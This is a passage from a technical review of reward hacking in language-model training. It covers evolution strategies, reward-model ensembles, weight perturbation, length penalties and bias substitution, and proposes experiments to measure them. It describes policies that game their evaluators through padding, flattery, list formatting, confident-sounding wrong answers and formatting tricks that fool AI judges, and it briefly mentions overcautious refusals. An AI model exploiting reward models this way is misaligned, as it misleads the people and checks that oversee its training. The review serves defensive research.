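where $\mu_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the data, $\rho$ is the size of the perturbation and $n$ increases with the size of the weights. Take $\rho = 1$ and two features with strengths 1 and 2. At $n = 2$, the weak feature grows at a rate of 1 and the strong one doesn't grow at all. At $n = 10$, the rates are 1.8 and 3.2. The network therefore relies on weak features first and on strong ones later. If the error eventually falls to zero and the solution settles in one direction, that direction is the same as for ordinary training, so the preference for weak features can be temporary.

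On handwritten digits, Moon and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation put relatively more emphasis on background pixels than ordinary training did. Background pixels are of little use for classifying digits, so a method that boosts weak features may boost the wrong ones.

Chang and Khanna, however, conclude that sharpness-aware minimisation strengthens the preference for simple solutions. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Chang and Khanna compare a general rule with memorising each example, while Springer's group compares a simple rule with a complex one when both hold for most examples. Padding and answering correctly are both general habits, so the image experiments by Springer's group are the closer analogy. They suggest that sharpness-aware minimisation might help a policy learn to answer correctly, but give no reason to expect the policy to stop padding.

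### How far evolution strategies drift

Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond the Best Guess* that evolution strategies push a model towards regions that are robust to changes in the weights. They found that models trained with evolution strategies solved more mathematics problems than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning when each model could make several attempts at a problem. Tests on mathematics problems with checked answers don't show whether those regions are free of exploits.

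Two other studies measured how far evolution strategies move a model's weights. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, trained four models separately with evolution strategies and GRPO. Evolution strategies ended 41 to 44 times as far from the starting weights as GRPO. For the smallest general-purpose model, the distance was 1.9 per cent of the length of the original weight vector, compared with 0.05 per cent for GRPO. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that evolution strategies moved a model with four billion weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did, although the two methods reached similar accuracy.

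Hoy and colleagues explain this distance as a random walk. Most directions in weight space hardly affect the reward, so noisy copies that differ only in those directions score about the same. The method still averages the noise from a limited number of copies, weighted by their scores, and this average never cancels exactly. The remainder accumulates from step to step. If the reward were completely flat, the expected squared distance after $T$ steps would be

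$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_T - \theta_0\|^2 = \frac{\alpha^2\, T\, d}{N},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $d$ the number of weights and $N$ the number of noisy copies. With their settings of $\alpha = 0.00075$, $N = 30$ and about four billion weights, the formula gives a distance of 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0, while GRPO had moved 1.0 and 1.8 at the same points in the training sequence.

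Such a close match means that nearly all of the movement was unrelated to the reward. Evolution strategies crossed flat ground because almost every direction was already flat, not because they moved towards a flat region and stayed there. Hoy and colleagues also tested models on the straight line between the two solutions and found no significant drop in accuracy. On these tasks, the methods had not ended up on separate peaks like those in the toy landscape. However, none of the tasks had a known exploit, so the methods might still end up on separate peaks where one exists.

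The same settings give an idea of how much the noise would disturb an exploit. Each noisy copy differed from the central model by noise of scale 0.0015 in every weight, which put it about 95 units away, whereas GRPO moved one unit to learn the first task. Along any one direction, however, a noisy copy was typically displaced by only 0.0015 units.

Suppose reinforcement learning had taught the model to pad by moving its weights one unit in one direction, and that the peak was also one unit wide. Under the bell-curve formula from earlier, the noise would lower this peak by about one part in a million. Halving it would take roughly 600,000 directions of the same width. Real noise could also disturb padding through weights that training did not change, so the true effect might be much larger. The calculation still shows that noise can be large in total yet hardly test the change that produced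 the exploit.

Chang and Khanna reach a compatible result for ordinary training with small random noise in the weights. In their analysis, the noise does not change which minima are stable and only makes training escape the unstable ones faster.

A flat region can also be unsafe, because the training reward may stay the same while other behaviour changes. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used evolution strategies to train a model on an arithmetic puzzle. After about 200 steps the model had almost stopped improving at the puzzle, but its accuracy on an older test of common sense kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best value. With GRPO, that accuracy stayed stable. In Hoy's experiment, accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent over four tasks with evolution strategies and rose to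 78.3 per cent with GRPO. But evolution strategies did better on an instruction-following test.

Ba and colleagues argue that a long drift need not cause forgetting. They reset most of the changed weights to their starting values, keeping only the larger changes, and performance on the trained task barely fell. Their models also kept most of their abilities on other tasks. Ba and colleagues attribute the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues saw to overfitting on only 200 training examples.

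The drift may therefore be mostly harmless, but harmful drift would not show up in a flat proxy reward. Hoy's group also measured how much training changed a model's responses on other tasks, relative to the change on the trained task. This ratio averaged 0.53 for evolution strategies and 0.23 for GRPO, with wide variation between runs. The low KL divergence in the conciseness experiment may therefore not extend to prompts outside the training task.

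### Measuring the flatness of a padding policy

None of the studies of length bias or sycophancy described so far measured how flat the resulting policy was in weight space. Hoy and colleagues moved their models' weights progressively further along the direction that each method had learned, and along random directions. Accuracy on the trained task changed more gradually along the direction from evolution strategies than along the one from GRPO. But those models had learned ordinary tasks with no known exploit, so the results don't show how much weight change a habit like padding would survive. This would not be especially difficult to test. Researchers could train one policy on a reward model that overvalues length and another, from the same starting weights, on a reward corrected for length. A third policy should learn a fragile exploit, such as the brackets and tags that fooled the small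 AI judge, to confirm that the test can detect a narrow peak.

They would then add random noise to each policy's weights, in many separate draws and at increasing scales. At each scale they would record the proxy reward, the length of the answers and an independent measure of correctness. They would compare the amount of noise at which padding loses half of its reward advantage with the amount at which the model loses half of its gain in correctness. If padding reaches its halfway point first, the defence has a real chance of working, but if correctness does, a preference for robust weights would favour the padding.

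Noise can also make a model repeat itself, which would look like padding, so the researchers should add the same noise to the starting model and check whether long answers still make sense. They should scale the noise to each layer, or match it by how much it changes the model's outputs, because equal noise in every weight can give different results for networks that compute the same function with differently scaled weights. Random noise would test the kind of flatness that matters for evolution strategies. For sharpness-aware minimisation, they would need to move the weights in the direction that lowers the proxy reward fastest and check whether padding or correctness declines more.

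An optimiser might still leave a flat region, so the last step would be to continue training the padding policy with evolution strategies on the same reward, at several noise scales. If the answers got shorter without becoming less correct, evolution strategies would have moved the policy away from the exploit. The same test on a sycophantic policy would need questions on which the user is known to be wrong, to distinguish agreeing less often from knowing less.

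## What happens when several evaluators must agree

Researchers have tested whether padding survives a change of evaluator by scoring each response with several reward models, called an ensemble, and training the policy on the combined score. An exploit that raises only one model's score should then gain little. The ensemble should work against exploits like those Bukharin's group found, which mostly failed to transfer between reward models. Whether it works against padding depends on how many of the reward models overrate padding.

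### Five reward models with separate pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the original test at Google in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, the largest with three billion weights. Each copy had different starting weights and a different sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which produced 25 reward models for each task and size.

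The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. The largest predicted annotators' choices between Reddit summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Models that shared their pretraining disagreed less, so changing only the fine-tuning seed gives a less diverse ensemble.

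Eisenstein and colleagues combined five reward models at a time, using the mean score, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalises disagreement. To make the scores comparable, they added a small term to the training loss that pulls the two rewards in each preference pair towards a sum of zero. Without this term, each model could have its own zero point, because the Bradley–Terry formula fixes only the gaps between rewards, and a median or minimum would be meaningless.

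The ensembles helped pick better summaries. When a single reward model of the largest size picked the best of several summaries, its pick beat the initial policy's summary 85.3 per cent of the time. The rate was 87.3 per cent using the mean score of five such models that shared their pretraining, and 90 per cent using the mean of five pretrained separately. Other ways of combining the scores gave similar results, but the mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum did worse overall.

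Ensembles also reduced reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for cases in which the proxy reward rose while the score from a larger T5 reward model fell. This happened most with single reward models and often with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining. When the members were pretrained separately, it happened only at the smallest model size. But the larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data, so it could make the same mistakes as the ensembles. PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen this data, also rated the ensembles higher, but its ratings showed more reward hacking. Earlier that year, Coste and others had reached a more optimistic conclusion about ensembles, using synthetic preference labels instead of human ones.

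### Exploits that survived the ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in how the trained policies wrote. They tracked each change for policies trained on a separately pretrained ensemble and for policies trained on its individual members.

- In the assistant task, about 8 per cent of the responses in the preference data were lists. After training, the share was about 50 per cent for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
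- Summaries doubled in length under the ensemble. Annotators had preferred slightly longer summaries, but even those were much shorter than what the policy ended up writing.
- The longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with its source, allowing for gaps, also doubled. The preference data showed only a slight preference for copying.

In another task, the reward models scored whether a summary was consistent with its source. The policies wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error. All five reward models gave such summaries higher scores, and ensembles brought only small gains.

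The lists are the most surprising case, because they were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so counting them in the preference data would not have revealed a bias. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong way once the policy writes responses far from the training data. Ensembles tend to disagree about borderline cases and be overconfident about unfamiliar ones. In one example, all the reward models gave a high score to a long reply that did not answer the question.

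### Shared and private errors

A little algebra explains why some exploits survive. Suppose judge $j$ misjudges a response by $e_j = c + u_j$, where $c$ is an error that all the judges share and $u_j$ is that judge's private error. If the private errors are independent of each other and of $c$, the average error $\bar e$ of $N$ judges has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{N}.$$

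With a shared variance of 1 and a private variance of 4, one judge has an error variance of 5. Averaging five judges reduces it to 1.8, which removes most of the private error. Adding more judges brings the variance closer to 1 but never below it, because averaging doesn't remove the shared error.

Disagreement between the judges reveals only the private part. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measure it as the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean, which has an expected value of

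$$\frac{N-1}{N}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

This is 3.2 for the five judges, and would still be 3.2 if the shared variance were 100, so penalising disagreement can't remove a shared error. If every judge gives lists an extra point, the mean, the median and the minimum all rise by one point and the standard deviation stays the same.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no other calculation on the judges' scores would help. If five judges all give long answers an extra point, then either long answers really are one point better or all five judges overrate them. The scores are identical in both cases, so distinguishing the two cases requires information about quality from outside the scores.

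They also bound how much a search can exploit the errors that remain. Suppose the policy writes $K$ responses and the ensemble picks the one with the highest average score. If large errors are no more common than under a Gaussian distribution with variance $v$, the ensemble overrates its choice on average by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K},$$

apart from any constant error that applies to every response to the prompt. With 32 responses, the limit is 5.9 for one judge, 3.5 for five and 2.6 for infinitely many. With 1,000 responses, it rises to 3.7 even for infinitely many judges, so a longer search can use up the benefit of adding them.

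The bound assumes that the judges' errors follow the same distribution throughout the search. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that react to earlier scores, provided the judges stay calibrated, but they say it doesn't cover training in which the policy keeps changing. This limitation matters for rare exploits. Suppose 8 per cent of the initial policy's responses are lists, and every judge gives lists one undeserved point. This adds only $0.08 \times 0.92$, or about 0.07, to the shared variance. If the variance of each judge's private error is 4 and the judges share no other error, the correlation between two judges' errors is under 0.02, so the errors look almost independent. But if the policy learns to write only lists, every response gets the undeserved point.

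In practice, judges' errors are far from independent. Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four reward models reduced error variance only as much as 1.5 independent judges would. This implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between the judges' errors, and at that correlation even infinitely many judges would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. The estimate is rough because they used another learned judge's scores as the measure of true quality. Random noise in those scores would look like an error shared by the whole panel, while any bias that judge shared with the panel would cancel out and go unnoticed.

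They also tested panels of one to five judges on GSM8K problems, where the answer key shows which solutions are correct. A very small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and each panel picked one. Averaged over the different numbers of solutions tried, panels of five picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges. No weighting of the judges did reliably better than a plain average. With 32 solutions, the average of five judges picked a correct one for 10 per cent of the problems, although about 37 per cent had at least one correct solution.

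### Four AI judges that accept wrong answers

AI judges from different model families might share fewer errors than five copies of T5. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K without giving the judge the correct answers. The judge read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". At first this worked about as well as checking the answers. Accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent, even though the judge was the model being trained.

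When training continued for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic. Some repeated the final answer many times, and others asserted that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". This crude form of confident tone raised the reward. Rentschler and Roberts attribute this effect to acquiescence bias, a tendency to answer yes whatever the question.

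Rentschler and Roberts repeated the experiment with four judges, adding models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families and averaging the four log-probabilities. The reward curve was smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. This is more striking because one low probability can greatly reduce an average of logarithms. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is −1.16, whereas if all four give it 0.5, the reward is −0.69. A trick that worked on only three of the judges would therefore have earned little. They report that the policy found templates that most of the judges endorsed.

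### Perturbing or averaging the reward model's weights

Running several reward models takes extra computation, so some researchers have tried to get a similar effect from one. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) ask how much a reward model would have to change to flip the sign of a response's advantage. The advantage is the response's reward minus the average reward of its group, and its sign determines whether training makes the response more or less likely.

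A typical reward model turns a response into a list of numbers, its features $h$, and multiplies them by the weights $w$ of its last layer. Ono and colleagues perturb only this layer. For a response with features $h_j$, advantage $A_j$ and group average $\bar h$, the smallest change to $w$ that can flip the sign has length

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}.$$

They then multiply the advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the change they want to guard against. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 1, but one is 2 away from the group's average features and the other is 10 away. Their values of $\Delta_j$ are 0.5 and 0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the advantages become 0.6 and −1, so training still encourages the first response but now discourages the second.

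The table shows the percentage of cases in which a separate evaluator preferred the trained policy's response to a reference response. The ensemble used three smaller reward models and a penalty for disagreement.

| Training method | Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 |
| A version of GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 |
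| Ensemble of three | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.3 |
| Perturbed last layer | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 |

The perturbation helped greatly in two of these three settings and made no difference in the third. The ensemble did worse than no protection on both summarisation tasks, and using larger reward models did not improve the ensemble with Pythia. Ensembles therefore do not reliably help, even though Eisenstein and colleagues found consistent gains when the reward models were pretrained separately.

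These win rates don't measure how any particular broad exploit changed. Responses were limited to 53 or 63 tokens, which left little room for padding. The evaluator had also supplied the preferences used to train the reward model, the same weakness as in the AlpacaFarm experiment described earlier.

Ono and colleagues conjecture that verbose or template-like responses often have a small $\Delta_j$, which would let their method filter them out. There is a reason to doubt this for length bias. Because $A_j = w\cdot(h_j - \bar h)$, the formula simplifies to

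$$\Delta_j = \|w\|\,|\cos\varphi_j|,$$

where $\varphi_j$ is the angle between $w$ and the response's deviation from the group average. Suppose padding moves a response's features in one direction. Padding twice as much then doubles both the advantage and the distance, leaving $\Delta_j$ unchanged. If the reward model relies heavily on length, $w$ points largely in that direction, and $\Delta_j$ is close to its maximum. The method would then treat a preference for length as one of the reward model's most trustworthy judgements.

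Another way to combine several reward models into one is to average their weights after fine-tuning, as *WARM* does (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024). This works because interpolating between the weights of models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network usually gives a model that still performs well. But requiring a shared pretrained network rules out the separate pretraining that made the ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues more diverse. And if the models differed only in their last layer, averaging their weights would give exactly the average of their scores, so any bonus they all gave would remain.

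Ramé and colleagues tested the method on summarisation. Montti, in *Search Engine Journal*, quotes their warning that it does not remove all "spurious correlations or biases inherent in the preference data". Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) later tested that kind of bias in *Alignment Tampering*. They used data in which the better answers also tended to contain an unwanted feature, such as the word "AI" or a brand name. They found that existing defences, including weight averaging, could not fully solve the problem without lowering the quality of the responses.

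### How different the evaluators would have to be

The number of biased judges matters more than the total number of judges. In the earlier sycophancy example, the reference model endorses a user's false belief 20 per cent of the time, and a reward gap of 0.24 with $\beta = 0.1$ raises this to 74 per cent. Suppose five judges score the responses, and some have this preference for endorsement while the others are neutral, but all agree on everything else. The policy then endorses the false belief at the following rates.

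| Judges that prefer endorsement | Mean score | Median score | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| 4 of 5 | 63% | 74% | 20% |
| 3 of 5 | 52% | 74% | 20% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 of 5 | 29% | 20% | 20% |

The mean dilutes the preference but cancels it only if some judges have the opposite bias, as some of the reward models that Fein's group tested did for length. The median removes the preference once most judges are neutral. The minimum needs only one neutral judge, but it also lets one judge veto a good answer that the other four recognise. Real judges also make errors that the others don't share, which may be why the minimum did worse than the mean in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

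An ensemble therefore needs at least one judge without the bias and a scoring rule that gives that judge enough influence. Separate pretraining did not produce such a judge for lists or summary length when the reward models had learned from the same preferences. On GSM8K, using judges from four model families did not prevent the collapse, and none of those judges had the answers.

Giving a judge different information seems to work better. Rentschler and Roberts went back to a single judge and showed it the correct answer for a small share of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer training when the judge saw answers to 10 per cent of the problems, and declined only slightly when it saw answers to 1 per cent.

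The logarithm in the reward may explain why so few answers were enough. Suppose an assertive wrong solution gets a "Yes" with probability 0.99 when the judge doesn't have the answer and 0.001 when it does, while a plain correct solution always gets 0.95. If the judge never has the answer, the wrong solution earns a higher reward, −0.01 compared with −0.05. If the judge has the answer 1 per cent of the time, the wrong solution's average reward falls to −0.08, below that of the correct one.

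Afrin and Shihab similarly recommend measuring judges' errors against two sources that work differently, such as an exact answer check and a separate judge, because two related language models may make the same mistakes. Even then, they estimate that they would need about 100,000 pairs of solutions for a useful guarantee for their GSM8K panel, and they had 80. Mathematics also has answer keys, while there is none for how long an answer should be or how warmly it should praise a poem.

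## Removing a broad exploit directly

A developer who knows that a reward model overrates long answers can measure length and remove its effect on the reward. This works regardless of where exploits sit in the reward landscape, and it works even on errors that every judge in an ensemble shares, because the developer supplies the missing information that length is not quality. But the reward model still overrates other features, and training may lead the policy to exploit one of those instead, which is called bias substitution.

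### Penalties and separate scores

The simplest correction subtracts a multiple of the unwanted feature:

$$\hat R(s,a) = \tilde R(s,a) - \lambda\,\phi(s,a),$$

where $\phi$ measures the feature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For length, $\phi$ is a token count. For sycophancy it has to be a trained detector. The one behind Papadatos and Freedman's agreement penalty, mentioned earlier, read agreement from the reward model's internal activations. The penalty made the selected feedback on poems less sycophantic, but as *Reward Bias Substitution* points out, they did not measure whether that feedback was any good.

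A second method trains the reward model to separate the feature from quality. ODIN, which Chen and others published in 2024, gives the reward model two outputs. Training pushes the first to correlate with length and the second not to, and reinforcement learning uses only the second. In their experiments, policies trained this way scored better than ordinary ones at the same response length.

Later tests of ODIN were less favourable. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a model with two billion weights on ODIN's quality output. After one pass through the data, the model's answers were four times as long as before training, and an AI judge never preferred them to the original model's. The test was harsh, since a model trained on the unmodified reward had a win rate of only 0.4 per cent. Still, an output that ignores length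 on the training pairs can evidently reward very long text once the policy's answers have moved away from those pairs.

Fu and colleagues had more success without targeting a specific feature. Like Li's group, they passed the difference between each response's score and a reference answer's score through a sigmoid, so the reward could never exceed 1. The resulting policy won 71 per cent of length-controlled comparisons with the original model. Its answers still grew by a third, because the cap limits how much reward any exploit can add but doesn't change which features raise the reward.

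*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin et al., 2026) splits the reward into three learned dimensions. If the differences between responses concentrate in one dimension, a controller lowers that dimension's weight and raises the KL penalty. The method beat GRPO with an ordinary reward model by 14.6 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval and produced shorter answers. But a bias that raised the scores in all three dimensions together would not trigger the controller.

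### Subtracting a learned direction

The third method edits the reward model's activations. Fein and colleagues took pairs of correct answers to the same question, one verbose and one concise, and recorded the reward model's final activations $h$ for each. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$ that stands for verbosity. They then removed each response's component along it:

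$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p.$$

If the reward is a weighted sum $w\cdot h$, the method changes it to $w\cdot h - (w\cdot p)(p\cdot h)$. The method is therefore also a penalty, but it measures the feature inside the reward model, as $p\cdot h$, and sets the penalty's strength, $w\cdot p$, by how much the model relies on that feature.

The edit depends on finding the right direction. Suppose $h$ has one coordinate for quality and one for length, and $w = (1, 1)$. With $p = (0, 1)$, the edit removes length and leaves quality unchanged. If the verbose examples had also been better answers, the direction might be $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead. The reward for a response with one unit of quality and no extra length would then fall from 1 to 0.16. Using correct answers on both sides of each pair guards against this.

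Fein and colleagues tried the method on five reward models and several biases. It reduced length bias in both directions, and also position bias, where the order of the answers affects their scores.

All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When the hedge came before a correct answer, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. After the edit, the models scored the direct version higher on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and the hedged version higher where they had not. The models therefore contained some information about their own reliability, which the preference for a confident tone had obscured.

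The edit did not work well on sycophancy or on what Fein and colleagues call model-style sensitivity, in which a reward model's score depends on how closely the text resembles a particular language model's writing. They suggest that such biases are entangled with quality and with each other, so no single direction captures them. Agreement may also be hard to isolate because it depends on what the user said, whereas length depends only on the answer. Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy with a linear detector, but on a narrower task and with different reward models.

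Accuracy on a standard reward-model test did not fall significantly after the edits. *Reward Bias Substitution*, which has the same two lead authors as Fein's paper, later used the edited models to pick the best of 64 answers. For four of the five models, the picks won between 51.5 and 54.4 per cent of length-controlled comparisons with the unedited model's picks, but for the fifth they won only 46.2 per cent.

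### What a length penalty did to confidence

Lamparth and colleagues, who wrote *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what else changes when training penalises length. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with three billion weights, and the reward

$$\hat R(s,a) = R_{\mathrm{RM}}(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{n(a)}{100},$$

where $R_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the score from a reward model with eight billion weights and $n(a)$ is the number of tokens. They trained with GRPO for 600 steps on general chat prompts, with $\lambda$ at 0, 4 and 8 and four random seeds for each value. At $\lambda = 8$, every 100 tokens cost 8 points.

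They then tested the policies on factual questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options. For TriviaQA, the model also had to state the probability that its answer was right. The table gives averages over the seeds.

| Measure | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
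| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and MMLU accuracy did not change. But the policy trained with $\lambda = 8$ got many more trivia questions wrong while reporting slightly higher confidence in its answers. Its confidence also predicted less well which answers were right. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty was responsible. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model gave up a correct answer under pressure, did not change significantly.

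Lamparth and colleagues explain the result through hedging. Reward models already score hedged answers lower, and hedges also add tokens. At $\lambda = 8$, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by another 0.8 points, so dropping it raises the reward in two ways.

That explains the more confident tone better than it explains the lost accuracy. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, with lower accuracy accounting for 15 of the 19 extra points and higher confidence for the other 4. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change, or whether the policy had begun to refuse questions. The evidence that the penalty did harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that optimisation shifted to confidence.

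The experiment also used only one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and it trained small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. Only the strongest penalty had a clear effect, and even with that penalty the 95 per cent interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29 to 52 per cent.

The policy had also barely begun to pad its answers, which grew by only 12 tokens without a penalty, and a 256-token limit left little room for more. Li's group used the same reward model without such a tight limit and saw answers double in length. Lamparth's strongest penalty made answers shorter than they were originally, so it probably removed useful text as well as padding. A gentler correction, such as Li's rescaled reward, might do less damage.

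### Six outcomes and one set of scores

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result of removing a feature by what happens to the true reward and to the other exploited features.

| True reward | Other exploited features stay the same | Another exploited feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

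On these results, the $\lambda = 8$ policy is a case of harmful substitution if TriviaQA accuracy is taken as the true reward. Overcorrection can happen because the penalty was too strong, in which case a weaker one will improve the true reward. It can also happen because the penalised feature carried real information about quality, and then there may be no strength that helps. Training at several penalty strengths can distinguish the two causes.

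Developers usually check a corrected reward model on an audit set, a fixed collection of responses. They might confirm that its scores no longer correlate with length and that it still picks the better answer in each pair. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can distinguish successful mitigation from substitution or overcorrection, even if developers know the true reward of every response in the set.

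A small example shows why. Suppose the reference model's responses vary in length, confidence and quality, each following a bell curve with variance 1. The proxy is the sum of the three, and the true reward is quality alone. Under a KL penalty with price $\beta$, the best policy moves the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$. Taking length out of the proxy therefore changes the average of feature $j$ by

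$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_j,\,x_{\text{length}})}{\beta}.$$

The table shows four possible reference models, with $\beta = 1$ and no correlation between confidence and quality.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
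| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the audit set are the same in every row, so every score computed on the audit set is the same too. Only the reference model's habits differ. In the third row, its longer answers are less confident, perhaps because they contain more hedges. The reward for length therefore kept confidence down, and removing that reward lets confidence rise even though the reward for confidence has not changed.

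The example changes the sign of a correlation in the proof's example. In the original, the other exploited feature falls, which Lamparth and colleagues also count as substitution. Their definition is too broad, because a correction that reduced both padding and overconfidence but also slightly reduced quality would count as harmful substitution.

The proof also holds only if the audit responses come from somewhere other than the reference model. Otherwise, a developer who knows $\beta$ can weight each response by $e^{\hat R/\beta}$ and estimate what the trained policy will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the reference model almost never writes.

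Lamparth and colleagues show the problem with a published correction by Huang and others, which fits a curve of reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it. In five reward models, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy gains reward by beating other answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The correction also lowered one model's accuracy at picking answers to school mathematics problems from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent.

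### Sycophancy in short answers

Substitution is more likely when exploited features are correlated, and length appears to be correlated with sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average than the rest, after allowing for differences between models and posts.

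That is roughly 30 tokens, so a penalty at $\lambda = 8$ would give the endorsement an advantage of about 2.5 points. A difference like this could easily arise, because telling people they were wrong usually takes an explanation.

The correlation depends on how one measures sycophancy. When the models gave a one-word verdict in a separate query, those that sided with the author had not written reliably shorter responses. The correlation can also reverse, as in a 2026 study by Beigi and others, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, in which a policy optimised to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy also showed more of the other. A length penalty might therefore reduce flattery in one setting and encourage it in another, so its effect is worth measuring each time.

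### Thirty papers on bias mitigation

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on removing biases from preference learning. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these came from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-tests. Another twelve reported better policies but did not check enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence.

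Several of the corrections still produced shorter answers that judges preferred, and some may have removed the bias without introducing another. The standard is also hard to meet, because nobody can list every feature that a reward model might overrate. A developer can at most show that no other feature it measured became the new exploit.

A few results suggest that substitution also occurs elsewhere. Miao and others retested a length penalty on three models with seven or eight billion weights, and win rates still declined late in training. They attributed the decline to overcautious refusals, which the penalty did not cover, but their only evidence was examples. Li and others found in 2023 that removing one known shortcut made image classifiers rely more on another.

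### Robust optimisation as one filter among several

A robustness-seeking optimiser and a direct correction miss different exploits, so it makes sense to use both. The optimiser is suited to exploits that nobody has identified and that stop working after a small change, such as the brackets and tags that fooled a small AI judge. Developers shouldn't rely on it to remove padding, flattery, confident tone or special-casing, all of which may survive the changes it makes to the weights. Those need a correction to the reward, better-informed evaluators or tests hidden from the model.

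The robust optimiser may also help protect the correction. If a policy evades a sycophancy detector with odd phrasings that work only under precise conditions, robust optimisation can plausibly remove them. It is much less likely to prevent a shift from long answers to confident ones, because a confident tone is probably about as broad an exploit as the padding it replaced. Combining direct correction with robust optimisation still needs testing.

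A low gradient norm doesn't show that the correction worked, since it can also mean that the policy uses the same exploit in every response. Lamparth and colleagues plotted the gradient norm during training, but they found the lost accuracy by asking the trained policy trivia questions. Developers should likewise measure the policy's own responses, including at least these four quantities:

- Length, in tokens, on a fixed set of prompts that the policy did not train on.
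- Confidence, on questions with known answers, reported together with accuracy. An average can hide a problem if confidence rises on wrong answers and falls on right ones, so developers should also check how well it separates the two.
- Agreement with the user, measured by how often the policy endorses a false claim or abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Agreement with true claims needs a separate count, because a policy that contradicts everyone would otherwise look like an improvement.
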